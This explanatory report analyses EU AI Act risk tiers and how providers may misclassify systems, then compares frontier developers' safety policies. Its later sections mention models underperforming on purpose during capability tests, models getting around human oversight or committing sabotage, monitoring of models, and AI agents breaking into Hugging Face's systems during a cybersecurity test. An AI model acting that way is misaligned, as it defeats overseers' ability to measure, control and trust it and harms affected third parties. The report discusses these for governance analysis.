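Article 6(3) says that the exemption applies where any of the four conditions is met, which supports the Commission's reading. A provider could argue that the article also requires proof of low risk, because its opening words exempt systems that pose no significant risk of harm. In the Commission's reading, the size of the possible harm is not a separate test, but influence on the decision is, because the opening words also refer to systems that do not materially influence decisions. A tool that fits the wording of a condition but sways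 decisions in practice should therefore not qualify for the exemption.

This approach is practical because an inspector can see whether a tool ranks applicants much more easily than anyone can estimate how many it will harm. Providers would also have a lot of freedom in making such an estimate, a problem Gasiola and colleagues warned about in risk measurement generally. However, the filter can put a harmful system in too low a tier even when the provider applies it honestly. It can also keep a fairly harmless system in the upper tier, because proving that a ranking tool is accurate and fair does not lower its tier.

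### Profiling and combined systems

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Profiling alone does not put a system on the list, so a music service can profile its listeners without being high-risk.

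A system that handles personal data is profiling only if it draws a conclusion about a person. The European Commission says that sorting people by age, sex or height may not count as profiling, depending on the purpose. Customs software that estimates whether a shipment breaks the rules does not profile anyone if it assesses the goods.

In one of the Commission's recruitment examples, software looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions, which could satisfy the condition on decision-making patterns. But the software also profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics, so it is high-risk. The rule therefore protects decision-makers as well as the people they decide about.

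The line may be hard to draw in similar cases. Under Recital 53 of the Act, software that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading can pass the filter. Looking for odd grades is different from evaluating the teacher, but a school could easily use the same results for both. In its benefits-office example, the Commission avoids this problem by stating that the software does not evaluate staff performance.

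A provider also cannot avoid a high-risk classification by dividing a product into parts that look harmless. If several components, including AI agents, together materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission classifies them as one system. A document sorter might be exempt when it works alone, but not when its output feeds a program that scores applicants. A component that is genuinely separate and has no such influence can still be exempt.

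### What an exempting provider must do

When a provider uses the filter, neither it nor its customers have the main high-risk duties. Some customers would otherwise have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still consulting on a template for that assessment in November.

Two duties take their place. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must write down its reasons for the exemption and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the written assessment to cover four things:

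- the system's intended purpose
- why it falls under Annex III
- which filter condition it meets, and why
- why it does not profile people

The provider must give this assessment, on request, to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration duty for exempted systems, as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced what providers have to submit. The amendment only deletes point 7 of Section B of Annex VIII, which required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and point 9, which required the EU countries where the system was available.

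A provider still has to give its contact details, the system's name, status and intended purpose, and the condition the provider relies on. A customer or journalist can therefore learn from the entry that a company considers its recruitment tool "preparatory", but the company no longer has to explain why, even briefly. An authority can get the full reasoning but has to ask for it.

A provider that decides its system is not on the Annex III list needs no exemption, so it does not have to document its assessment or register the system.

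### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, 16 months later than the Act originally required. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had been slow to set up their authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

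If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but other systems have no final date. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if its provider made no significant design changes. Software under active development will probably change too much to stay exempt, but the rule gives providers a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

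### A tool that sorts job applications

The classification of recruitment software depends heavily on the facts that the provider chooses to state. EU AI Act Docs' *Article 6(3) Non-High-Risk Determination Memo* is a sample of an exemption document that a website generates for $49. It concerns a fictional company, BrightPath HR Solutions, whose tool sorts job applications into folders by advertised role, department and stated qualifications. Recruiters at BrightPath's clients then go through the folders.

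The early questions are easy to answer. The company describes its tool as AI-powered, none of the bans covers it, and it is not part of a regulated product. But it falls within Annex III, which includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". According to the memo, the tool is covered by Annex III but exempt, mainly because its task is preparatory and also because it meets the narrow procedural condition.

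On the facts stated, the exemption probably applies. The European Commission's examples of a narrow procedural task include software that sorts school applications by the grade or level the applicant has applied for. Such software uses information in the application and does not judge whether the applicant is suitable. Sorting job applications by advertised role is very similar, and BrightPath states that its tool does not rank, score, recommend or filter candidates.

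The memo is an incomplete record of the decision, though. It doesn't discuss profiling, which the Commission expects the assessment to address because profiling would rule out the exemption whichever condition the tool met. Its list of the company's remaining duties omits registration, so a provider that followed it would miss a legal requirement. Its formal conclusion also cites Article 6(1), although systems listed in Annex III fall under Article 6(2). Every section of the website does end with advice to get a lawyer's review.

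A buyer could correct those mistakes fairly easily. Checking whether the memo's facts are true would be harder, because the website generates the memo from information the provider supplies. The sample states that the tool "cannot and does not influence the outcome" of a recruitment decision, but gives no test results to support this. If the tool put an engineer's application in the marketing folder, the recruiter hiring engineers might never see it. The filter does not require the provider to measure how often that happens.

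The least clear detail in the memo is that the tool sorts by "stated qualifications". This could mean that it copies an applicant's degree into a tag, which only restates what the applicant wrote. It could also mean that it puts everyone without a particular degree into a folder that recruiters are unlikely to open, which would filter candidates. A reader can rule out the second design only by relying on the company's statement that the tool does no filtering.

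Now suppose that BrightPath adds a "good fit" label to some applications. The tool becomes high-risk, even though recruiters still see every application and make every decision. The label is a judgement about a candidate, so the task is no longer narrow and procedural. It also evaluates the individual case, which the European Commission does not accept as preparatory. The other two conditions don't apply, because nobody has assessed the candidates before the tool runs. The tool also uses personal data to evaluate someone's suitability for a job, which is profiling, and profiling rules out the filter altogether.

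Applying the draft guidelines to several versions of the tool gives these results:

| What the tool does | Likely tier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications by advertised role | Exempt | It uses fixed categories and makes no judgement |
| Adds a tag with the applicant's stated degree | Probably exempt | It repeats information without evaluating it |
| Hides applications that lack a required degree | High-risk | It filters candidates |
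| Adds a "good fit" label | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles candidates |
| Feeds its tags to a program that ranks applicants | High-risk | The two programs together influence the decision |

BrightPath's advertising could also undermine its memo. If the company told customers the tool would help them find the best candidates faster, an authority could treat that as evidence of a different intended purpose. A customer could cause a similar problem by setting up its own "strong candidate" tag, and might then become the provider of a high-risk system itself.

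The public database might not reveal any of this. BrightPath could register its tool as one that organises job applications and performs a preparatory task, and the entry could stay the same after an update added the label. To discover the change, a person would have to look at the updated product or hear about it from someone who had.

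## Why systems are put in too low a tier, and who checks

Under the AI Act, a provider can put its product in too low a tier by mistake or to save money. The authorities that check classifications have to deal with both.

### Honest mistakes

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people who build and manage AI systems apply the Act's tiers. They turned the classification rules into a series of questions in a web tool, and two legal experts checked that the questions matched the law. 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff tried it. Eleven classified a real system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the tool logged how long they took and which help they opened.

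Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act refers to 20 such laws, each with its own scope and procedures, and few software developers know them well. One system in the study checked train camera footage for movements that looked like a fight. To classify it, the person in charge might have to work out whether it is a safety component, whether one of the 20 laws covers it, and whether that law requires an outside assessment.

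The researchers also watched people struggle with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". The EU's machinery rules define a safety component differently, so an engineer who knows those rules could apply the wrong definition without noticing. The terms may now be somewhat easier to apply. The Commission published guidelines on the meaning of "AI system" in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, and the 2026 amendments rewrote the definition of "safety component". Providers still need to know when product law requires an outside assessment.

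Honest mistakes can also put a system in too high a tier. When the tool asked about banned practices, several of the people observed thought about how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. This often led them to a wrong answer, probably one stricter than the law requires. Not knowing that a product law applies is more dangerous, because it tends to make people choose too low a tier.

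The study measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy, so 21 out of 67 is not an error rate. Some of those 21 people may have reached the right answer, and some of the other 46 may have been wrong without realising it. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications in the sessions they watched but give no count. They also warn that people who are unsure may carry on with an answer that could be wrong.

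In a follow-up survey of the observed group, half said they felt confident using the tool without help. Only a quarter said the wording of the questions had caused them difficulty, but the researchers had sometimes explained the wording when asked. The people who worked alone rated having an expert to contact highest, yet only six of the 67 opened the contact details. They used definitions and examples much more. Schnitzer and colleagues recommended an official catalogue of classified systems, and the Commission's draft guidelines now provide something close to one.

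These results come from a single industrial company, whose engineers may know more product law than the staff of a software start-up. But the participants worked without the company's legal and compliance departments, which would normally help with such decisions. A small provider may have no such departments. It can ask the Commission's AI Act service desk or a national authority, but it may not realise that it needs to.

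### Language models as classifiers

A language model could classify systems more cheaply than a lawyer. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. One model wrote 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit a particular tier. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, then looked up relevant articles of the Act and assigned each description to a tier. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

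| Intended tier | Descriptions | Placed correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 70 | 62 | 89% |
| High-risk | 86 | 76 | 88% |
| Limited risk | 84 | 74 | 88% |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29 | 29% |

The model missed ten of the 86 high-risk systems. Davvetas and colleagues do not report which tiers it chose for them, but at most one can have been labelled minimal-risk, because the model gave only about 30 descriptions that label and 97% of those labels were correct. It put the other nine or ten in the limited tier or the banned tier, and only those in the limited tier would be under-classified.

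Most of the model's errors put systems in too high a tier. It did this with 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems, mainly placing them in the limited tier. Under the Act, a provider that followed this advice would make some unnecessary disclosures but would not have to meet the high-risk requirements. That is a fairly good pattern of errors for a first check that a lawyer will review.

Real products would probably be harder to classify. The model that wrote the descriptions was given the intended tier of each one, and some of them make it obvious. One banned system is a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers without their conscious awareness. A company selling it would more likely call it in-store audio marketing. Davvetas and colleagues also define the limited tier partly by the Act's article on data quality, which applies to high-risk systems, so the boundary in their test differs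 from the legal one. They present the result as a demonstration and call for legal experts to validate the dataset.

They tested only one small model, and a stronger one may well do better, but any model would have to rely on the description it received. If a provider left out that its recruitment tool hides some applicants, the description would give no grounds for placing the tool in the high-risk tier. Automated classification can therefore help a provider that wants to classify its system correctly, but it does little to stop a provider from understating the risk.

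### When a low tier pays

A simple calculation shows when a provider interested only in money would choose too low a tier. Let *C* be the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, *q* the chance that an authority detects and punishes the misclassification, and *F* the fine. Under-classifying pays when the expected fine is smaller than the cost:

*qF < C*, or *q < C/F*

With an illustrative cost of €40,000 and a fine of €500,000, the break-even chance of being fined is 8%. A provider that expects a lower chance saves money on average by choosing the wrong tier. The 8% covers the whole time the product is on sale, so for a product sold for five years it is equivalent to about 1.7% a year.

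The Commission estimates the cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. With the same fine, the break-even chance would be between 4.8% and 8.1%. But Mills notes that the estimate is for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other providers will pay more.

The size of the extra cost was in dispute soon after the Commission proposed the Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that one high-risk product would cost a small business up to €400,000 in total. Its figure included a quality management system, which is a company's documented procedures for developing and checking its products. Commission staff replied that they had left this out of their own estimate because most companies making AI systems already had one, and that including it would be "misleading",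 as ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports.

CEPS (2021), the research institute whose study the Center for Data Innovation had drawn on, also thought the €400,000 figure was too high. It estimated that an entirely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. It pointed out that only companies without such a system would pay the full cost, and that further products would cost less once the system existed.

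Adding the set-up cost to the Commission's estimate gives a rough figure for a company starting from nothing. The size of the fine is just as uncertain. Mills puts the maximum fine for violations other than banned practices at €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with sales of €2 million, 3% is €60,000. The table shows the break-even chance of punishment for several combinations of cost and fine.

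| Cost avoided | €60,000 fine | €500,000 fine | €15 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €23,850 (Commission, low) | 40% | 4.8% | 0.16% |
| €40,400 (Commission, high) | 67% | 8.1% | 0.27% |
| €216,850 (with new quality system, low) | Over 100% | 43% | 1.4% |
| €370,400 (with new quality system, high) | Over 100% | 74% | 2.5% |

Where the break-even chance is over 100%, the fine is smaller than the cost of complying, so complying would be more expensive even if the fine were certain. Yearly maintenance costs, which the table leaves out, would make a low tier even more tempting. A large company that already has a quality system and could face a fine in the millions has little to gain from cheating. A small company selling its first product has much more to gain and probably has less legal help, so the same firms may well be both tempted to cheat and prone to honest mistakes.

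A provider that is caught would lose more than the fine. An authority can order it to meet the high-risk requirements, so the provider would pay the compliance cost late instead of avoiding it. This lowers the break-even chance in the original example from 8% to 7.4%. A provider may also lose customers. Mills reports that contracts increasingly require suppliers to guarantee compliance with AI rules and that buyers now compare suppliers on this, but doesn't say how many do. If discovery cost the provider another €300,000 in lost sales and customer claims, the break-even chance would fall to just under 5%.

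Customers will not always push in that direction, because when a tool is exempt, the company using it also escapes its own high-risk duties. A bank with a large compliance department might insist on seeing the evidence for an exemption, while a small employer might be glad that its recruitment software comes with less paperwork.

The calculation also leaves out honesty. Many providers would classify a product correctly even if nobody checked. But money can influence honest providers too. In a borderline case, they can choose the cheaper of two plausible readings and sincerely believe it is the right one.

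### Choosing how to measure risk

A provider can also understate a risk without making a false statement. Gasiola and colleagues show that the reported risk depends heavily on which event's probability the provider chooses to report. Suppose that a recruitment tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 100,000 and handles a million applications a year. The chance of harm is 0.001% per application, but the chance that at least one person is harmed in a year is almost 100%, and the average is about ten people. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wanted a low tier would naturally quote the one per application.

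Providers can also understate a system's risk by testing it too little. If a provider tests 1,000 applications and finds no wrongful rejections, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero. A more cautious estimate uses the highest rate consistent with that result. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is about 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongful rejections in a million applications. Gasiola and colleagues point out that using the simple estimate gives providers a reason to collect little data. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

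Under the Commission's reading, the Article 6(3) filter leaves less room for this because it depends on what a tool does, not how likely the tool is to cause harm. Gasiola and colleagues instead read the article as allowing a system on the high-risk list to leave the upper tier if it has a low probability of interfering with people's rights. If the Court of Justice agreed with them, a system's tier could depend on the choice of measure.

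Some of the bans already depend on probability. The Act prohibits, for example, systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities in certain ways if they cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to. A provider that measures the chance of harm per conversation could persuade itself that its product is legal, even if a few of its million users are likely to suffer badly each year.

### Three ways to game the classification

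The simplest way to game the test is to state a narrow purpose in the official documents and sell the product for a wider one. The terms of service might limit an assistant to drafting emails while the company's website shows it shortlisting job candidates. In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including contracts, usage policies, technical documentation and advertising.

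This kind of gaming is probably the easiest to catch, because a competitor or journalist can compare the provider's website with its terms of service. The legal definition of intended purpose covers a provider's statements as well as its written materials, but statements made in a private sales demonstration would be harder to prove, because an inspector would need a witness or a recording.

The rule also leaves a gap, because the Commission treats foreseeable misuse as by definition outside a system's intended purpose. A provider that consistently excludes recruitment from its assistant's purpose could therefore keep the lower tier even if it suspects that some customers use the assistant to screen CVs. Those customers may then become responsible for the high-risk duties themselves.

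Another tactic is to add a person who approves whatever the system recommends. A recruiter might click "confirm" under each ranking so the provider could say that a human makes the decision. The European Commission rejects this in paragraphs 70 and 71, stating that a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

More subtly, a provider could change the order of the work, because two of the filter's conditions cover tools that act after a person has finished a task. It could ask recruiters to give each applicant a quick star rating and then have the software "refine" it. This should not qualify under the Commission's draft, because the human assessment must be complete and a tool that improves it may not produce a materially different result. In the provider's documents, though, the arrangement could look like a real second check. To tell the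 difference, an inspector would need to know how long recruiters spent on their ratings and how often the software changed them, and an exempt provider does not have to log either.

A provider might also split one high-risk product into parts that each seem to qualify for the filter. To address this, the Commission proposes to judge connected parts as one system (paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 of the draft).

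That works best when one company makes all the parts. Suppose instead that one company sells software that extracts degrees and years of experience from CVs, and another sells an AI tool that sorts records of any kind. An employer connects them to rank its applicants. Neither seller designed or advertised a ranking system for recruitment, so each may have classified its own product correctly. The employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the products' purpose, perhaps without knowing it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies in such cases.

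The draft has a reasonable legal answer to each tactic, but the authority still has to find the facts. It can read a misleading advertisement without leaving its office, but it would probably have to see how a customer uses the system to expose a token review or a chain of connected products.

### Inspection and fines

Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority can examine whether a provider was right to treat its system as not high-risk. If the provider was wrong, the authority can require it to meet the high-risk rules and take corrective action. According to the European Commission, the authority can also impose penalties under Article 99 if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those rules.

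The authority has to establish what the system is for and what it does before it can correct the tier. To impose the fine for circumvention, it also has to show why the provider chose the wrong tier. A provider that made an honest mistake should therefore have to fix it without paying that fine, which is fair while the rules are new and the guidelines are still in draft.

The requirement also weakens the deterrent, because a provider that cheated can claim to have been confused. That claim will often be believable, since nearly a third of the people who worked alone in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had difficulty with the questions, even with a purpose-built tool. If an authority could prove circumvention in only half of the cases it detected, the break-even chance of detection in the original example would double from 8% to 16%.

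The best evidence of circumvention would probably be a contradiction, such as a provider calling its product a ranking tool in an internal message but registering it as preparatory. Splitting a product for no technical reason might also be evidence. A provider that exempts its product must keep a written assessment, which commits it to a description that an inspector can test. But an assessment that looks careful could also make a wrong answer seem more like an honest mistake.

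Until recently, some countries had not decided who would do these checks. The Act's chapters on governance and penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission reported delays in naming national authorities and the outside bodies that assess products. Once named, an authority also needs inspectors who understand both the law and the software. The main high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so countries still have a year to hire these inspectors.

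Deterring cheating may not take many inspectors. Suppose a country has 1,000 registered exemptions and its authority examines 80 of them at random while the products are on sale. Each provider then has an 8% chance of being inspected. If each inspection took two weeks, all 80 would take one inspector more than three years, a workload even a modest authority could manage. But an inspection deters only if it is likely to expose a wrong tier and lead to a fine. If only one in four inspections of cheating providers did so, the authority would have to examine 320 systems to deter as much cheating as 80 inspections that always did.

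Random checks of the register would also miss providers that never registered because they decided their product was not on the high-risk list. An authority would depend more on complaints, news reports and its own searches of the market to find them.

Buyers can do some of the checking. The European Commission encourages companies to look up an exemption in the EU database before they buy a system. The entry no longer gives the provider's reasons, so a buyer that wants to read the full assessment will have to negotiate for it. A large employer or a public body can make access to the assessment a condition of the contract, while a small firm may have to accept the provider's word.

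### How far the pollution evidence carries

Marion and West studied chemical spills in Massachusetts and found that paid contractors' scores bunched just below the cut-off for closer state oversight. Their study is only a partial guide to what providers will do under the Act.

The Act is weaker in one respect, because a provider needs no licence to classify its own product, while the Massachusetts contractors had licences to lose if the state found that they had cheated. The Act is stricter about what counts as grounds for a lower tier. A contractor could change a site's tier by shading a few points on a scoresheet, whereas a provider has to fit its product into one of four descriptions, and a product that profiles people can't qualify for a lower tier however the provider describes the rest of it.

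The study's percentages therefore can't predict how many AI systems will end up in too low a tier. The study also relied on numerical scores, which exemptions under the Act won't have. Because every site had a score, Marion and West could see the suspicious cluster below the cut-off without revisiting any spills. An authority could look for weaker signs, such as an unusually large share of recruitment tools claiming to be preparatory, but it would still have to examine the products to check those claims.

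## How AI developers decide which safety level a model needs

A large general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer sorts it by what tests show it can do. The non-profit METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

### From a new model to a safety level

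The developer first decides whether a model needs full testing, because companies release many small updates and testing each one thoroughly would take too long. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any older model if OpenAI lets customers train it further or publishes its weights, the numbers anyone would need to run it independently. If a model tested below the thresholds, smaller copies of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

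This first decision is a triage step, and if a developer wrongly passes over a model, it never runs the tests that could reveal the mistake. Small changes can also add up. If a developer compared each update only with the previous one, twelve updates that each improved a skill by 5% would together improve it by about 80%, though none would look important alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly guards against this by comparing a new model with those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, so an update that skipped analysis can't become the new baseline.

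Developers next test the model's capabilities. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can then order slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known software flaws into attacks. The model might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

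The developer must also judge whether the tests revealed everything the model can do. A model that refuses to answer, or lacks the right tools, will seem less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may find better methods after release. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, the framework calls for a method that overcomes this or a deliberately high estimate of its ability. Developers can easily overlook these precautions. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had not let the model reason step by step or keep the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

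Comparing the results with a threshold takes judgement, because most thresholds are descriptions rather than scores. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. No test measures that directly. For example, a model can answer every exam question about a virus correctly but give little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

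A named person or committee then makes the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the EU's voluntary code for advanced models must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Splitting the work this way makes it less likely that the only person checking a model is the one who wants to release it.

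Finally, the developer applies the safeguards for that threshold. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, limit who can use it, monitor what it does and protect its weights from theft. The safeguards for a high tier can be expensive, so developers have a financial reason to prefer a low one, as providers do under the AI Act. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it is used with tools, including inside the company, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it checks.

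### Three developers' policies

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Capability thresholds, each with planned protections | High and Critical, in three areas of risk | Critical Capability Levels in several areas of risk |
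| What triggers reassessment | A report every three to six months, plus extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not yet addressed | Checks throughout a model's life |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or someone the CEO designates, with advice from a safety group | People inside the company |
| What outsiders see | Redacted reports, with outside review in some cases | Test results and reasons for major releases, sometimes redacted | Limited outside involvement |
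| Internal use | Covered if a model adds significant new risk | Covered in part at High and fully at Critical | Covered, with wider oversight since 2025 |

Under its safety framework, OpenAI tracks risks in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger, so it needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development as well. The framework covers only very large harms, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

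OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders appoint the group's members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders may test a model when OpenAI thinks it warrants deeper study and a suitable tester is available.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework called for the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update, and OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security rules. Whether that pause was the halt the framework called for depends on whether the new rules count as adequate safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training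 and deployment together. Three months later it published safeguards for research, internal use and release, including training without an internet connection and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A policy that took effect only at release would have been too late to prevent this.

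OpenAI has a second set of tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy a Californian law and the EU's code. The framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. Its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical. It mainly covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

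Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy linked each level of capability to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if its competitors do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

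Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for protections it already has, which it applies to models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make known chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced abilities, it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, because it found lists of controls too rigid. This allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it is harder for outsiders to check than whether a company has installed a required control, because experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

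At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after they decide. Both must approve the report, however, if the decision relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The full report goes to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns anonymously.

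Anthropic's risk reports cover an unreleased model if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. This includes any model that does large-scale research without human direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes a review conducted before a model is deployed internally.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and it expanded oversight of internal use, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In the April 2026 version, it raised the security standard for models with dangerous potential for misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups. *Google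 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers this an improvement but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", so the choice is largely the company's unless the law requires it.

The same ability can fall in different tiers at different companies. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI has probably doubled the speed of progress and seems likely to increase it further. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical tier requires developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the speed of progress, it could meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI test, although OpenAI also classifies a research agent with superhuman ability as Critical.

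Unlike providers under the AI Act, these companies write their own categories and can revise them as models approach a threshold. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and July 2026. The July version clarified that a model does not meet the threshold if AI is only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady. This is reasonable, and Anthropic recorded it in a public changelog. But readers have to follow such changes closely to tell whether a model stayed in a lower tier because of its abilities or because the definition changed.

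### When danger can't be ruled out

Test results are often inconclusive, so a policy needs a rule for uncertain cases. A developer can choose to move a model to a higher safety level only when tests show that it is dangerous, or to do so whenever tests fail to rule that out.

Anthropic followed the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It could not clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but it applied the stronger protections as a precaution while it continued to study the model. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard, ASL-2.

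Suppose a company sets its threshold at the point where novices with a model's help complete a dangerous laboratory task half the time. It tests 20 novices and seven succeed, which is 35%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. That range includes 50%, so the trial neither shows that the model is over the threshold nor rules it out. The model therefore stays in the lower tier under the first rule and moves up under the second.

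The rule also affects how much testing a company wants to do. If 70 out of 200 novices succeeded, the plausible range would shrink to about 29–42%, and the model could stay in the lower tier under either rule. A company that has to rule out danger therefore gains from running the larger trial, while one that moves models up only on proof of danger has less reason to look for it. Gasiola and colleagues found the same problem with simple risk estimates under the AI Act.

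Expected costs usually favour caution too. In an invented example, releasing a model over the threshold without extra safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. If effective safeguards cost $50 million, they are worth buying whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 2.5%. A developer that waited for proof would release models without safeguards even when the chance was much higher. Waiting would make sense only if safeguards cost a large share of the expected loss.

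A cautious rule puts more harmless models in the upper tier, where users face refusals and delays. As models improve, it also becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that on some tests a poor score can show that a model is below a threshold, but a good score does not prove that it has crossed it. Once models pass all the easy tests, a developer following the cautious rule has to pay for harder ones or put every new model in the upper tier.

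OpenAI has followed the cautious rule in some cases, including Astra in August. Its governance framework describes having done this "out of an abundance of caution", which is not a promise to do it every time. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group may also conclude that a model is below High if its automated test scores stay under the warning levels.

Anthropic responded differently to doubt in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its then-current threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had crossed it and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It kept the model in the lower tier but published a report on the model's sabotage risk. The report gave outsiders some of the information they would have received if the model had moved up, but without the higher tier's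 other safeguards.

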